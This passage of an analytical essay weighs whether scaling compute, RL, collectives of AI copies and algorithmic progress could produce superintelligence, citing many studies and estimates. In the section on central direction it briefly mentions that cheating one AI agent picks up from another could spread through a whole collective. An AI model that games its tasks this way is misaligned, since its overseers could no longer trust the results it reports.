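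Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow by a factor of 1,000,000 to produce the same gain. Earlier research suggests that test-time compute would have to grow by a factor of about 1,000, and RL needs twice as many factors of ten (six instead of three).

Scaling up RL was nevertheless an efficient way to improve models at first, because labs had been using so little compute for it. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL takes as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training now take as much compute as pretraining. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase in Grok 4's training compute would require five new data centres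 for every processor in the original one, and five years of the world's electricity.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the RL figures come from a few data points on charts with missing labels, and that RL methods have probably improved a lot since o1. It points out that the best recipe in Khatri and colleagues' study had more than twice the slope of a common older method. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, so a jump that took 1,000,000 times as much RL compute would then take 1,000 times as much. That is no longer absurd, though it is still ten times the increase pretraining needs.

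More recent evidence from a large lab is mildly encouraging. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the share of training problems its model solved, both on the first attempt and within 16 attempts, rose steadily with the logarithm of RL compute. The model also improved on problems it had not seen in training. Meta published no absolute compute figures, so outsiders can't tell how much compute these gains required.

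Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from RL that used little compute. Progress since then has been very fast. But labs have changed their algorithms, training data and use of test-time compute at the same time, so nobody outside the labs can tell how much of the progress came from RL compute alone.

A tenfold increase in test-time compute brings a larger gain, but users pay for it every time. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argued that test-time compute accounted for most of the improvement in early reasoning models. One Anthropic reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor. But these costs fall quickly. Epoch AI found that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. RL can also shorten the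 reasoning. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning, and on some tests the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens.

Ord objects that longer thinking gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. This distinction matters less for ASI than it seems, because ASI is defined by its results, and human organisations also achieve theirs partly by taking longer. But ASI must also be fast, and a single chain of reasoning that is ten times longer takes roughly ten times as long to produce.

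Most of these curves are close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale over the range researchers have measured, so exponential growth in compute produces steady gains. If a score rises 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, it rises 15 points a year when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about 10 points a year when growth slows to 4.5-fold. The practical value of those points can still accelerate, because the last few points of reliability matter most on long tasks.

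### The argument from search

Even steady gains would not be enough if ASI needed something that compute can't provide. There is a theoretical argument that it doesn't, based on the idea that intelligence is mostly search. On this view, learning is a search through possible explanations and planning is a search through possible futures, so more compute allows more search and therefore more intelligence.

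Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence scores an agent over every task a computer could simulate. A task's weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it, so a task that needs ten more bits counts for about a thousandth as much.

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, begins with every computable hypothesis about how its surroundings work and what they reward, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them. It then chooses the action with the best expected long-run reward across all the hypotheses. It explores when learning more is likely to increase that reward, and stops when it is sure enough. A specialised system can beat AIXI on a particular task, but not on the weighted average.

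No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. But a computer can approximate AIXI by running every program up to a certain length for a limited time. The approximation keeps improving as more compute allows longer programs and longer running times, so in this sense compute is enough in principle.

But the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of length, so ten times the compute extends the search by only about 3.3 bits, even if longer programs take no longer to run. If compute grew tenfold every year for ten years, the search would gain about 33 bits, or roughly four characters of program text.

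Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. A player has around 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking five moves ahead for each side means checking almost 3 quadrillion sequences. Ten times the compute isn't enough to extend that search by even a single move by one player. Chess engines became strong because they also got better at evaluation (judging who is winning without playing the game out) and at skipping unpromising moves. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, and that the gains come from searching more efficiently.

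The best-known case for compute is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It argues that general methods that use growing compute have, in the long run, beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. This is compatible with algorithmic efficiency also mattering. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned to evaluate chess positions by playing against itself, without any human games. More compute improved its evaluations only because researchers had designed an algorithm that could use it, and because the rules of chess determine exactly who has won.

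Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining a large model to predict a huge variety of text produces a rough but computationally feasible approximation of AIXI's predictor, and that reasoning and planning could supply the rest of AIXI. They say the arguments for this are incomplete and inconclusive, and current models still have trouble with learning after training, very long contexts and robust planning. So more compute can probably make a system much more capable, but how much depends on the algorithm.

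### Limits that apply to any ASI

Some limits would remain however good the algorithms became. Physics limits how fast signals can travel, how little energy a computation can use and how much information fits into a given space. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The work needed to solve some problems exactly probably grows exponentially with their size, though approximate solutions are often good enough.

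AIXI also implies a limit on learning. Its method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes possible on average over all computable environments, so once a system predicts that well, no amount of extra compute can make up for missing evidence. Many of those environments are nothing like our world, so we can't use this average to work out how much data an ASI would need in medicine or economics.

Most of these limits don't count against ASI, because human organisations face them too and an ASI only has to do better than they do. The exception is time, because an ASI must also be about ten times faster, and more compute can't make cells grow or patients age faster. If answering a question requires watching patients for ten years, an ASI could design a better study, but it could not get the answer in one year unless it found a way to predict the outcome without waiting.

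## Many copies working as one organisation

Even if no AI system ever became cleverer than a person, more compute could still run more of them, and together they might amount to an ASI. The argument has four premises:

1. An AGI is software, so its owner can copy it.
2. The copies can run fast and in parallel.
3. The copies can work together as an organisation.
4. An organisation with enough copies outperforms any human organisation on virtually all tasks.

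Copying and running software is routine, so the first two premises depend mostly on the supply of compute. It is much less certain that huge numbers of copies could coordinate, or that coordination would make up for each copy's limits.

### The advantages of digital minds

People pass on what they know slowly, through speech, writing and years of teaching. Copying an AI system reproduces its memory as well as its program, so the copy starts with everything the original has learned. A company could train one specialist in patent law, start 10,000 copies of it in the morning and stop them in the evening. It could also save a system's state before a risky job and restore it if the job went wrong. The owner can also speed the system up by moving it to faster chips, or pause it for years.

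Copies of the same model can also pool their experience. Each copy calculates how its parameters should change based on what it has just done, and the average of those changes is then applied to every copy. Developers already do this during training, though not normally once a model is in use. Genewein and colleagues warn that an agent can't always learn to make decisions just by watching another agent's behaviour, because a record of what the other agent did may leave out what it knew at the time.

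An AI organisation would also have an advantage in communication. A chief executive who reads 250 words a minute would need more than eight weeks, working full-time, to read one page from each of 10,000 employees. Present models can take in several books in seconds. The DeepMind report suggests that an AGI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, so an AI organisation would need fewer layers of management. Current models still have trouble with very long inputs, though, so this is partly a prediction about better models.

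The computer scientist Neil Lawrence doubts that high-bandwidth communication is only an advantage. He argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little of what they think, and that machines without this limit may never need them. Training on human text gives AI models many of our abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

### How many copies could run

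The number of copies that can run at once is the available computing capacity divided by what each copy needs. If a human-level system needed one H100-equivalent to work at human speed, the chips running at the end of 2025 could have supported 12 to 16 million copies. If it needed 1,000, the same chips could have supported only 12,000 to 16,000 copies, and many companies employ more people than that.

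Even an expensive AGI would not stay scarce for long if compute kept growing. The table starts with 10,000 copies and applies the growth rates for effective compute given earlier. It also uses a rough estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cited by Genewein and colleagues, that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year.

| Growth per year | After one year | After three years | After five years |
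|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5×, better chips and algorithms with flat spending | 45,000 | 910,000 | 18 million |
| 7.5×, at the recent growth in AI chip sales | 75,000 | 4.2 million | 240 million |
| 10×, Genewein and colleagues | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 25×, MacAskill and Moorhouse | 250,000 | 160 million | 98 billion |

The number of copies would grow 25-fold a year if, for example, computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and the compute needed per copy fell tenfold a year. The price of a fixed level of performance has been falling by about tenfold a year. But part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which the growth in capacity already includes, and part from competition between suppliers. So 25-fold is probably too high for a lasting trend.

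All four rows assume that the copies get the same share of the world's chips each year and that the model stays the same. If developers switched to a model that needed ten times as much compute to run, they could run only a tenth as many copies, which would set them back a year at tenfold annual growth. They might still switch, because a better model can be worth more even with fewer copies.

### Work that has to be done in order

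Extra copies speed up a project only if they can work on it at the same time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the largest possible gain:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that can be divided, and s is how many times faster that part gets done. Suppose a project would take one worker ten years, and 80% of it can be divided. Ten copies would do the eight years of divisible work in 0.8 years, but the other two years of work would still take two years. The project would take 2.8 years, a speedup of 3.6. With 100 copies the speedup is 4.8, and no number of copies can raise it above five.

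Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot trained one agent to create specialised helpers and run them in parallel, which cut the waiting time by a factor of 4.5. By the same formula, at least 78% of that work must have been divisible.

Amdahl's law is a particular problem for ASI because the human organisation it has to beat is already enormous. On the project above, 20,000 human experts would get almost all of the fivefold speedup, so a million copies working at human speed would finish at almost the same time. For the million copies to finish in a tenth of the experts' time, a project would have to be more than 99.999% divisible. Faster copies avoid this problem because they also speed up the part that has to be done in order. So for an ASI made of human-level systems, speed probably matters more than numbers, except where the work involves waiting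 for the physical world.

More copies can still help in ways the formula leaves out. It describes a fixed job done by a fixed method, but a large group can choose a different method. An engineer who would normally test one design, learn from it and then try the next could instead have a thousand copies test a thousand designs at once. This wastes a lot of effort, but it allows some sequential work to be done in parallel.

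### Experiments with teams of agents

Amdahl's law also leaves out the overhead of coordination. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this overhead by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers together. In the second, an orchestrator (a coordinating agent) handed out the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined debate with an orchestrator. The experiments covered 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Every team had the same tools and total computing budget as the single agent.

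The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a team with an orchestrator 63%, because one agent could read company filings while others looked at the news or business operations. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and the teams between 17% and 35%. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the crafting was necessary. Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

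Teams also tended to help less when a single agent was already good. Once a single agent's success rate passed about 45%, adding agents usually made results worse. But on office tasks, where one agent succeeded 63% of the time, agents debating as equals reached 66%. Doubling the team multiplied the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) by about 3.3. Kim and colleagues calculate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns for a task that takes one agent seven.

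This is good evidence that poor organisation can cancel the benefit of extra agents, but weaker evidence against a collective of AGIs. The agents in these experiments shared a fixed budget, whereas each new copy in the argument for ASI comes with its own compute. That budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt. The teams had at most nine agents, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The agents that worked separately also had no way to pick out the best answer, so their poor results don't apply to problems with a good verifier.

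Fred Brooks described this problem in software teams in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. He argued that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because the number of pairs who may need to talk rises so quickly. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 10,000 people form about 50 million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI teams building applications. The number of tokens used per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, so a larger team could still be worth the extra tokens.

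Companies have long faced this problem, and they still grow to hundreds of thousands of employees by limiting who has to talk to whom. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends studying how firms grow, and adding agents only while the benefit clearly exceeds the added overhead. Genewein and colleagues call for "multi-agent scaling laws" to predict how a group's ability changes with its size. This research examines how larger groups use more tokens in total to work faster, and they cite as part of it 2026 work by Ord on "swarm scaling" and by Tomašev and colleagues on delegation between agents. No such law yet has a track record close to that of the scaling law for pretraining.

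### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents, far more than in any of these teams, worked together for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether smooth flows always stay smooth. The agents proved that they don't always stay smooth when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, because its speed can become infinite in a finite time. A computer checked the proof.

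The agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours, which would have taken one agent at the same speed about 100 years. This is the strongest evidence so far that a very large collective can do important intellectual work. But it does not show that the problem needed 10,000 agents, since no smaller team attempted it under the same conditions.

A collective of agents can tackle a mathematical problem in two ways. It can split a proof into smaller results and give each to a different agent, as a company divides the work on a product. It can also have many agents try the whole problem, or rival approaches to it, and keep whatever succeeds. If each agent had one chance in 10,000 of success and the attempts were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents succeeded. The number of agents and the length of the run don't show how much OpenAI's collective used each method.

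A proof checker makes both methods much easier. An agent can build on another's result without trusting or rechecking it, and a single success among thousands of failures is easy to find. Most organisations have no such check on their plans, and they couldn't try 10,000 of them.

It is also disputed how much of the central idea came from the agents. According to Live Science and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. The dispute does not affect whether the proof is correct. But if people supplied the method, the run is evidence that a collective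 of agents can carry out a difficult plan very quickly, and weaker evidence that it can come up with one.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the speed can become infinite even without an outside force. Their proof also relied heavily on AI, and Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). So a very small human team with AI help can solve at least some problems of this kind.

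The Navier–Stokes run was not quite a test of ASI even in mathematics. People had failed to solve the problem for 26 years, but 20,000 experts had probably never worked on it full time, as they would in the DeepMind definition. The run is even less informative about organisations in general, because the agents had a fixed goal and a perfect test of success, and did not have to win customers, negotiate with suppliers or wait for a factory to be built.

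### A million average people and one exceptional scientist

One objection to this route is that a million people of average ability might not be able to replace one exceptional scientist. They would easily beat the scientist at checking a million pages for errors. But on a problem like general relativity, at least one of them would have to be capable of the key idea, and the others would have to recognise that it was right.

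A random million people will include about a thousand who are in the top 0.1% at any given ability, while a million copies of the median person will include none. But AI developers can copy their best system, and if they ever built one as good as an exceptional scientist, they could run a million copies of it. The thought experiment is therefore a strong objection to collectives of average systems, but a much weaker one to collectives of systems that are already superhuman at some things.

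Identical copies may also add little because they make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 advisers are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they always give the same answer, the vote is right 60% of the time, no better than a single adviser. Copies of a model fall between these extremes because they can receive different instructions and information, and their answers are partly random.

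Some evidence suggests that agents become more alike as their group grows. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) tested an existing method for simulating groups of agents, measuring the realism of the results and the diversity of the agents. Going from 100 to 500 agents raised realism only from 81.8% to 82.0%, while diversity fell from 43.2% to 33.3%, probably because the method repeatedly condensed information until the agents behaved alike. With a new method that preserved the differences between agents, realism rose from 82.9% to 85.3% and diversity fell less. The loss of diversity therefore depends partly on how the group is organised, though simulating a group realistically is very different from solving a problem.

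Mixing different models is a remedy only if they are all good enough to contribute. Kim and colleagues found little benefit from it in a small test on web research. With an orchestrator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

Genewein and colleagues think large enough groups of AGIs would probably be superhuman at least quantitatively, meaning that they would get through more work than any human group. They leave open which kinds of problem this would cover. That seems right, because the argument is strong for work that is easy to divide and has a reliable test of success, but much weaker for the rest of what an ASI has to do.

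### Central direction or a market of agents

For a collective to count as a single ASI, it should be able to act as one. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups can have beliefs and aims distinct from those of their members. Suppose a company will launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable. One of its three directors thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but unprofitable, and the third thinks it is profitable but unsafe. Two directors think it is safe and two think it is profitable, yet only one would launch it. The company needs a procedure that settles on a consistent view, even if most of its directors disagree with part of it. A fully automated company could use such a procedure too, and pursue one plan for years while individual agents came and went.

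Central direction might suit AI better than people. Senior managers in a human organisation know little of what their staff know, because every layer of management condenses the information it passes on. AI copies can report in much more detail, and if they share a goal, they don't need pay or promotion to motivate them. But they also share weaknesses. A mistake at the top could spread through the whole collective, as could cheating that one agent picks up from another.

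The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could collect all the knowledge scattered through an economy, and that prices let people coordinate without one. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to AI agents in *Economy of Minds*. The agents all use the same model but have different instructions, including a condition for when to act. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents whose condition is met acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. If agent A bids 3 and acts, and agent B then bids 5 and earns a reward of 10, B pays A 5. A makes a profit of 2 and B a profit of 5, so A profits from setting up B's success despite earning no reward directly. Agents that run out of money are removed, and new agents imitate the rich ones with small changes.

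On questions about company finances, the market of agents raised its score from 45% to 60% over 30 training tasks. A single agent with access to all the tools scored 45%, and another system that also improved with experience scored 50%. The evidence is less clear in mathematics, where the best run with a small Llama model reached 57.0%, above the single agent's 51.9%, but the average over several runs was 43.9%.

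Qi and colleagues object to central orchestrators because all information has to pass through one agent, which gets harder as the group grows. That is a reasonable worry about a collective of millions, but their experiments don't test how a market would manage even thousands of agents working at once. Only the winning bidder acts at each step, so the results are evidence that a market can get specialists to take turns well.

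## Better algorithms and new kinds of model

A collective's abilities depend on how each copy uses its share of the chips, and therefore on its algorithms. The tenfold estimate for effective compute already includes an assumed threefold improvement in algorithms each year. Better algorithms might also give AI systems abilities that the current kind of model lacks at any size.

### How fast algorithms improve

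Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition. The training compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Few language models have exactly the same score, so researchers usually fit a statistical model to the scores of many models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that pretraining became about 3 times more efficient each year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put models that had taken different tests on one scale of ability. On that scale, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units, and better algorithms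 add 0.297 units a year. A year of algorithmic progress therefore raises ability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Newer estimates vary even more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year when RL and other later training are included. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year, using only models that reached an ability with less compute than any earlier model.

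Experiments give much lower figures. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models with each year's public designs and data for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), and found a gain of 1.57 times a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports about 1.6 when model size and data stay fixed. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the rate for running models by pooling one estimate of that rate with three for training.

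| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | – | 16–60× |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Patel and Han | Small pretraining experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, mainly for running models | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

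These differences grow enormously over a decade. A gain of 1.6 times a year compounds to about 110 times, and a gain of 6 times a year compounds to about 60 million times.

The high estimates rest on weak data, because labs rarely disclose their training compute. The statistical models also usually treat all labs as equally efficient at any given date, whereas *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same ability. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can also make training appear to need less compute than it did. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The experiments, by contrast, are tiny by industry standards and leave out RL, which has brought much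 of the recent progress.

### Less compute, less data or a new ability

A method that needs less compute may still need just as much data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The low end of that range, ten trillion, is 50,000 times the human figure.

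The human genome is too small to store much of what people know, which counts against the reply that evolution has already done most of a person's training. The genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution may still have produced a good way to learn.

Larger models learn more from the same data, but under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, size can't close the gap. At the best balance of model size and data, the size and data terms in the loss are about equal. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could roughly double without raising the loss. With the corrected exponents, this reduces the data needed by a factor of only about seven.

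A different training method might do better. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes training extremely large models on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets, with very large adjustments at each step. This is speculative, and Gwern says such a model would perform poorly until near the end of training, so a lab might give up too early.

Poor data efficiency matters little for common office work, because a developer can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. It matters much more for an ASI, which would also have to solve problems with hardly any data, such as a new disease.

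The usual measure of efficiency works badly for advances that make an ability possible for the first time. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, for example, more precise arithmetic raised the ceiling for RL to 61%. The old recipe could not have reached 60% with any amount of RL compute, so the efficiency gain at that score is infinite. Hernandez and Brown argue that first making an ability possible is probably a larger part of progress than the later reductions in the compute it needs. Annual rates of efficiency gain may therefore miss the kind of progress that matters most for ASI.

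### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. They took a small modern language model and removed its improvements one at a time. Most had raised efficiency less than twofold. Even with published estimates for inventions they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

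They then compared LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM, the older kind of model, reads text in order and carries forward a summary of it. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now standard, lets each piece of text draw directly on all earlier pieces. Its advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

If that trend continued up to the training runs of 2023, switching to transformers made training 352 times more efficient. The better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute progress mostly to small improvements that add up.

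This makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a lab trains the same improved transformer every year and only adds compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows 63% a year, but its efficiency relative to a basic transformer stays at a factor of 2 because the algorithm hasn't changed.

Forecasts that multiply growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency treat the two as independent. If much of the measured efficiency gain came from using more compute, these forecasts count some of the growth twice, and a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. In the earlier projection with flat spending, effective compute grows 3.4-million-fold in ten years. If algorithmic efficiency improves only 1.6-fold a year, the rate from experiments at fixed size, effective compute grows about 6,300-fold.

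*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, but doubling T raises ability to 400.

The same paper suggests a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because compute was growing so fast. If compute stopped growing, they would look for other kinds of improvement, though it is hard to say how many they would find.

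The evidence for scale dependence also involves a long extrapolation. The largest transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude in compute. In 2024, Ho and colleagues looked for changes in the scaling exponents and found them negligible. Models also improved in the year before Epoch AI's article without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does.

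Better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of improvements in data made training 12 times more efficient, while six years of improvements in model design made it only 3.7 times more efficient. But the experiments understate the value of design work, much of which went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down. Better filtering may also help small models more than large ones. Most of the datasets were selected from the same web text, which limits how far this kind of progress can go.

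*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) adds that newer models train on large amounts of material chosen to raise benchmark scores. The older Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than the newer Qwen3, but no benchmark tests for that. Measured progress may therefore overstate progress on work that resembles neither the benchmarks nor the training data.

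Algorithmic progress toward ASI would therefore probably slow without more compute. While compute keeps growing, scale-dependent algorithms help developers by making each further increase more useful.

### What the present kind of model lacks

Genewein and colleagues distinguish changes that extend the present approach from changes that replace it. The main extensions under development are learning after training, long-term memory and planning.

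A model whose parameters are frozen after training can learn on the job only by keeping a record of what happened. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works in six fields. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure names and inconsistent price formats, and it scores higher if it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so the agent must also discard some of what it has learned.

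To separate learning from prior ability, they ran each system with and without its earlier experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system captured 25.4% of the possible gain from experience, about the same as improving from 40 out of 100 without experience to 55 with it. It did this by keeping its whole history in its context, the text a model can take into account at once. Dedicated memory systems did worse, and the most expensive captured only 8.6%. Agents often failed to revise wrong early conclusions despite feedback. The systems used models from earlier in 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so today's best would probably score higher.

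A transformer needs much more computation to handle a longer context. Each token can draw on every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and a million tokens form about 500 billion pairs. Retrieval systems avoid this by storing records outside the model and fetching the few that seem relevant, but this works only if they fetch the right ones. Alternatives to the transformer such as Mamba compress earlier text into a summary of fixed size, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the summary may leave out a detail that turns out to be important.

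The other option is to keep changing the parameters. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models twenty facts one after another. The models could recite a new fact more easily than they could use it, and later updates disturbed earlier facts. Sometimes a model stopped using a fact but still rated it as more likely than it had before learning it, so some of the forgetting was only partial.

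Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into new training or by restricting how the parameters may change. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that replays its experience from actual use during RL updates. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that frozen models also have a practical advantage. Safety reviews and integration tests apply to one exact set of parameters, so a model that changes every day would constantly need new reviews and tests.

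A system can plan by learning a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and trying out plans in it before acting. DeepMind's MuZero did this in 2020 for board games and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. The physical world is much harder to predict. A robot's model may fail when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected. According to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), Wang, Yann LeCun and two colleagues have developed a world model that adapts to such surprises while it plans. This combines planning with continual learning, but only for robot tasks, not for anything like running a company.

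New hardware could bring a larger change. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's neurons, which are inactive most of the time and signal in brief pulses, while analogue chips calculate with continuous physical quantities instead of digits. Both could use much less energy, but Genewein and colleagues treat them as speculative. Developers would also have to find algorithms that work well on them, since current ones were designed for existing chips.

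### The case for replacing it

Richard Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" is the best-known argument for compute, thinks language models are a dead end. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) summarises his view that these models can't learn on the job and that no amount of scaling will change that. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about their new company, Oak Lab, he says language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also argues that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must constantly update what it has learned.

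Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable". NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* outlines his proposed design, in which every part learns continually. The system also learns a separate learning rate for each parameter, so settled knowledge could change slowly while newer knowledge changed fast. The agent sets itself subtasks based on features it has noticed, and plans with a learned model of the world. Oak Lab aims for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, but nobody has built anything close to it.

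François Chollet objected in 2019 that developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough data, and argued that intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills (Fletcher and Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*). LeCun has long argued that a system needs an adequate model of the physical world to plan, and that predicting text does not give it one.

Together these objections make a fairly strong argument. An ASI must handle situations that nobody has written about, often with little data. Current models get their skills from huge amounts of data prepared in advance, and then stop learning. The scaling law gives no reason to expect that size alone will fix either problem.

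The usual reply is that developers keep adding missing capabilities without starting over. Language models that once answered immediately and had no tools have given way to ones that reason at length, run programs and work for days, and most are still transformers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models brought as large an improvement as the transformer did. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on Sutton* argues that imitating people and learning from experience complement each other, so a language model could be the starting point for an agent that learns on the job.

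Recent results in mathematics support this reply. The proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations was not in any model's training data, so current kinds of model can go well beyond imitation. But mathematics suits them unusually well, because a model can practise on any number of problems and have its proofs checked automatically. The critics' argument is much stronger for work in which experience is slow and expensive to gather.

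Both sides may be right. If a future transformer updates its own parameters every day, developers could call it an extension and Sutton could call it the new architecture he asked for. How hard the missing abilities are to add matters more than what the result is called. The low gains in Asawa and colleagues' tests suggest that continual learning was still far from solved in mid-2026, though they don't show that it requires a completely new kind of model.

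### Forecasting a break

Nobody can predict a new paradigm in detail without more or less inventing it. Genewein and colleagues think a new paradigm is most likely to emerge after the present approach stops improving, because researchers have little reason to abandon a method that still works.

The past gives only a rough idea of how often such breaks happen. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the move to transformers alone accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain between 2012 and 2023. One break of that size in eleven years would imply about a 60% chance of at least one more in the next ten, but a single event is very weak evidence for a rate. AI systems such as DeepMind's AlphaEvolve now also search for algorithms, which could make breaks more frequent.

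Early signs of a better successor to the transformer would be easy to miss. The transformer's own lead was modest at small scale, and a better model might even do worse than a transformer in small tests. Researchers should therefore check whether a method's advantage grows with more compute, which takes several expensive training runs. So a shortage of compute could delay both the discovery and the use of a new kind of model.

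## AI that does AI research

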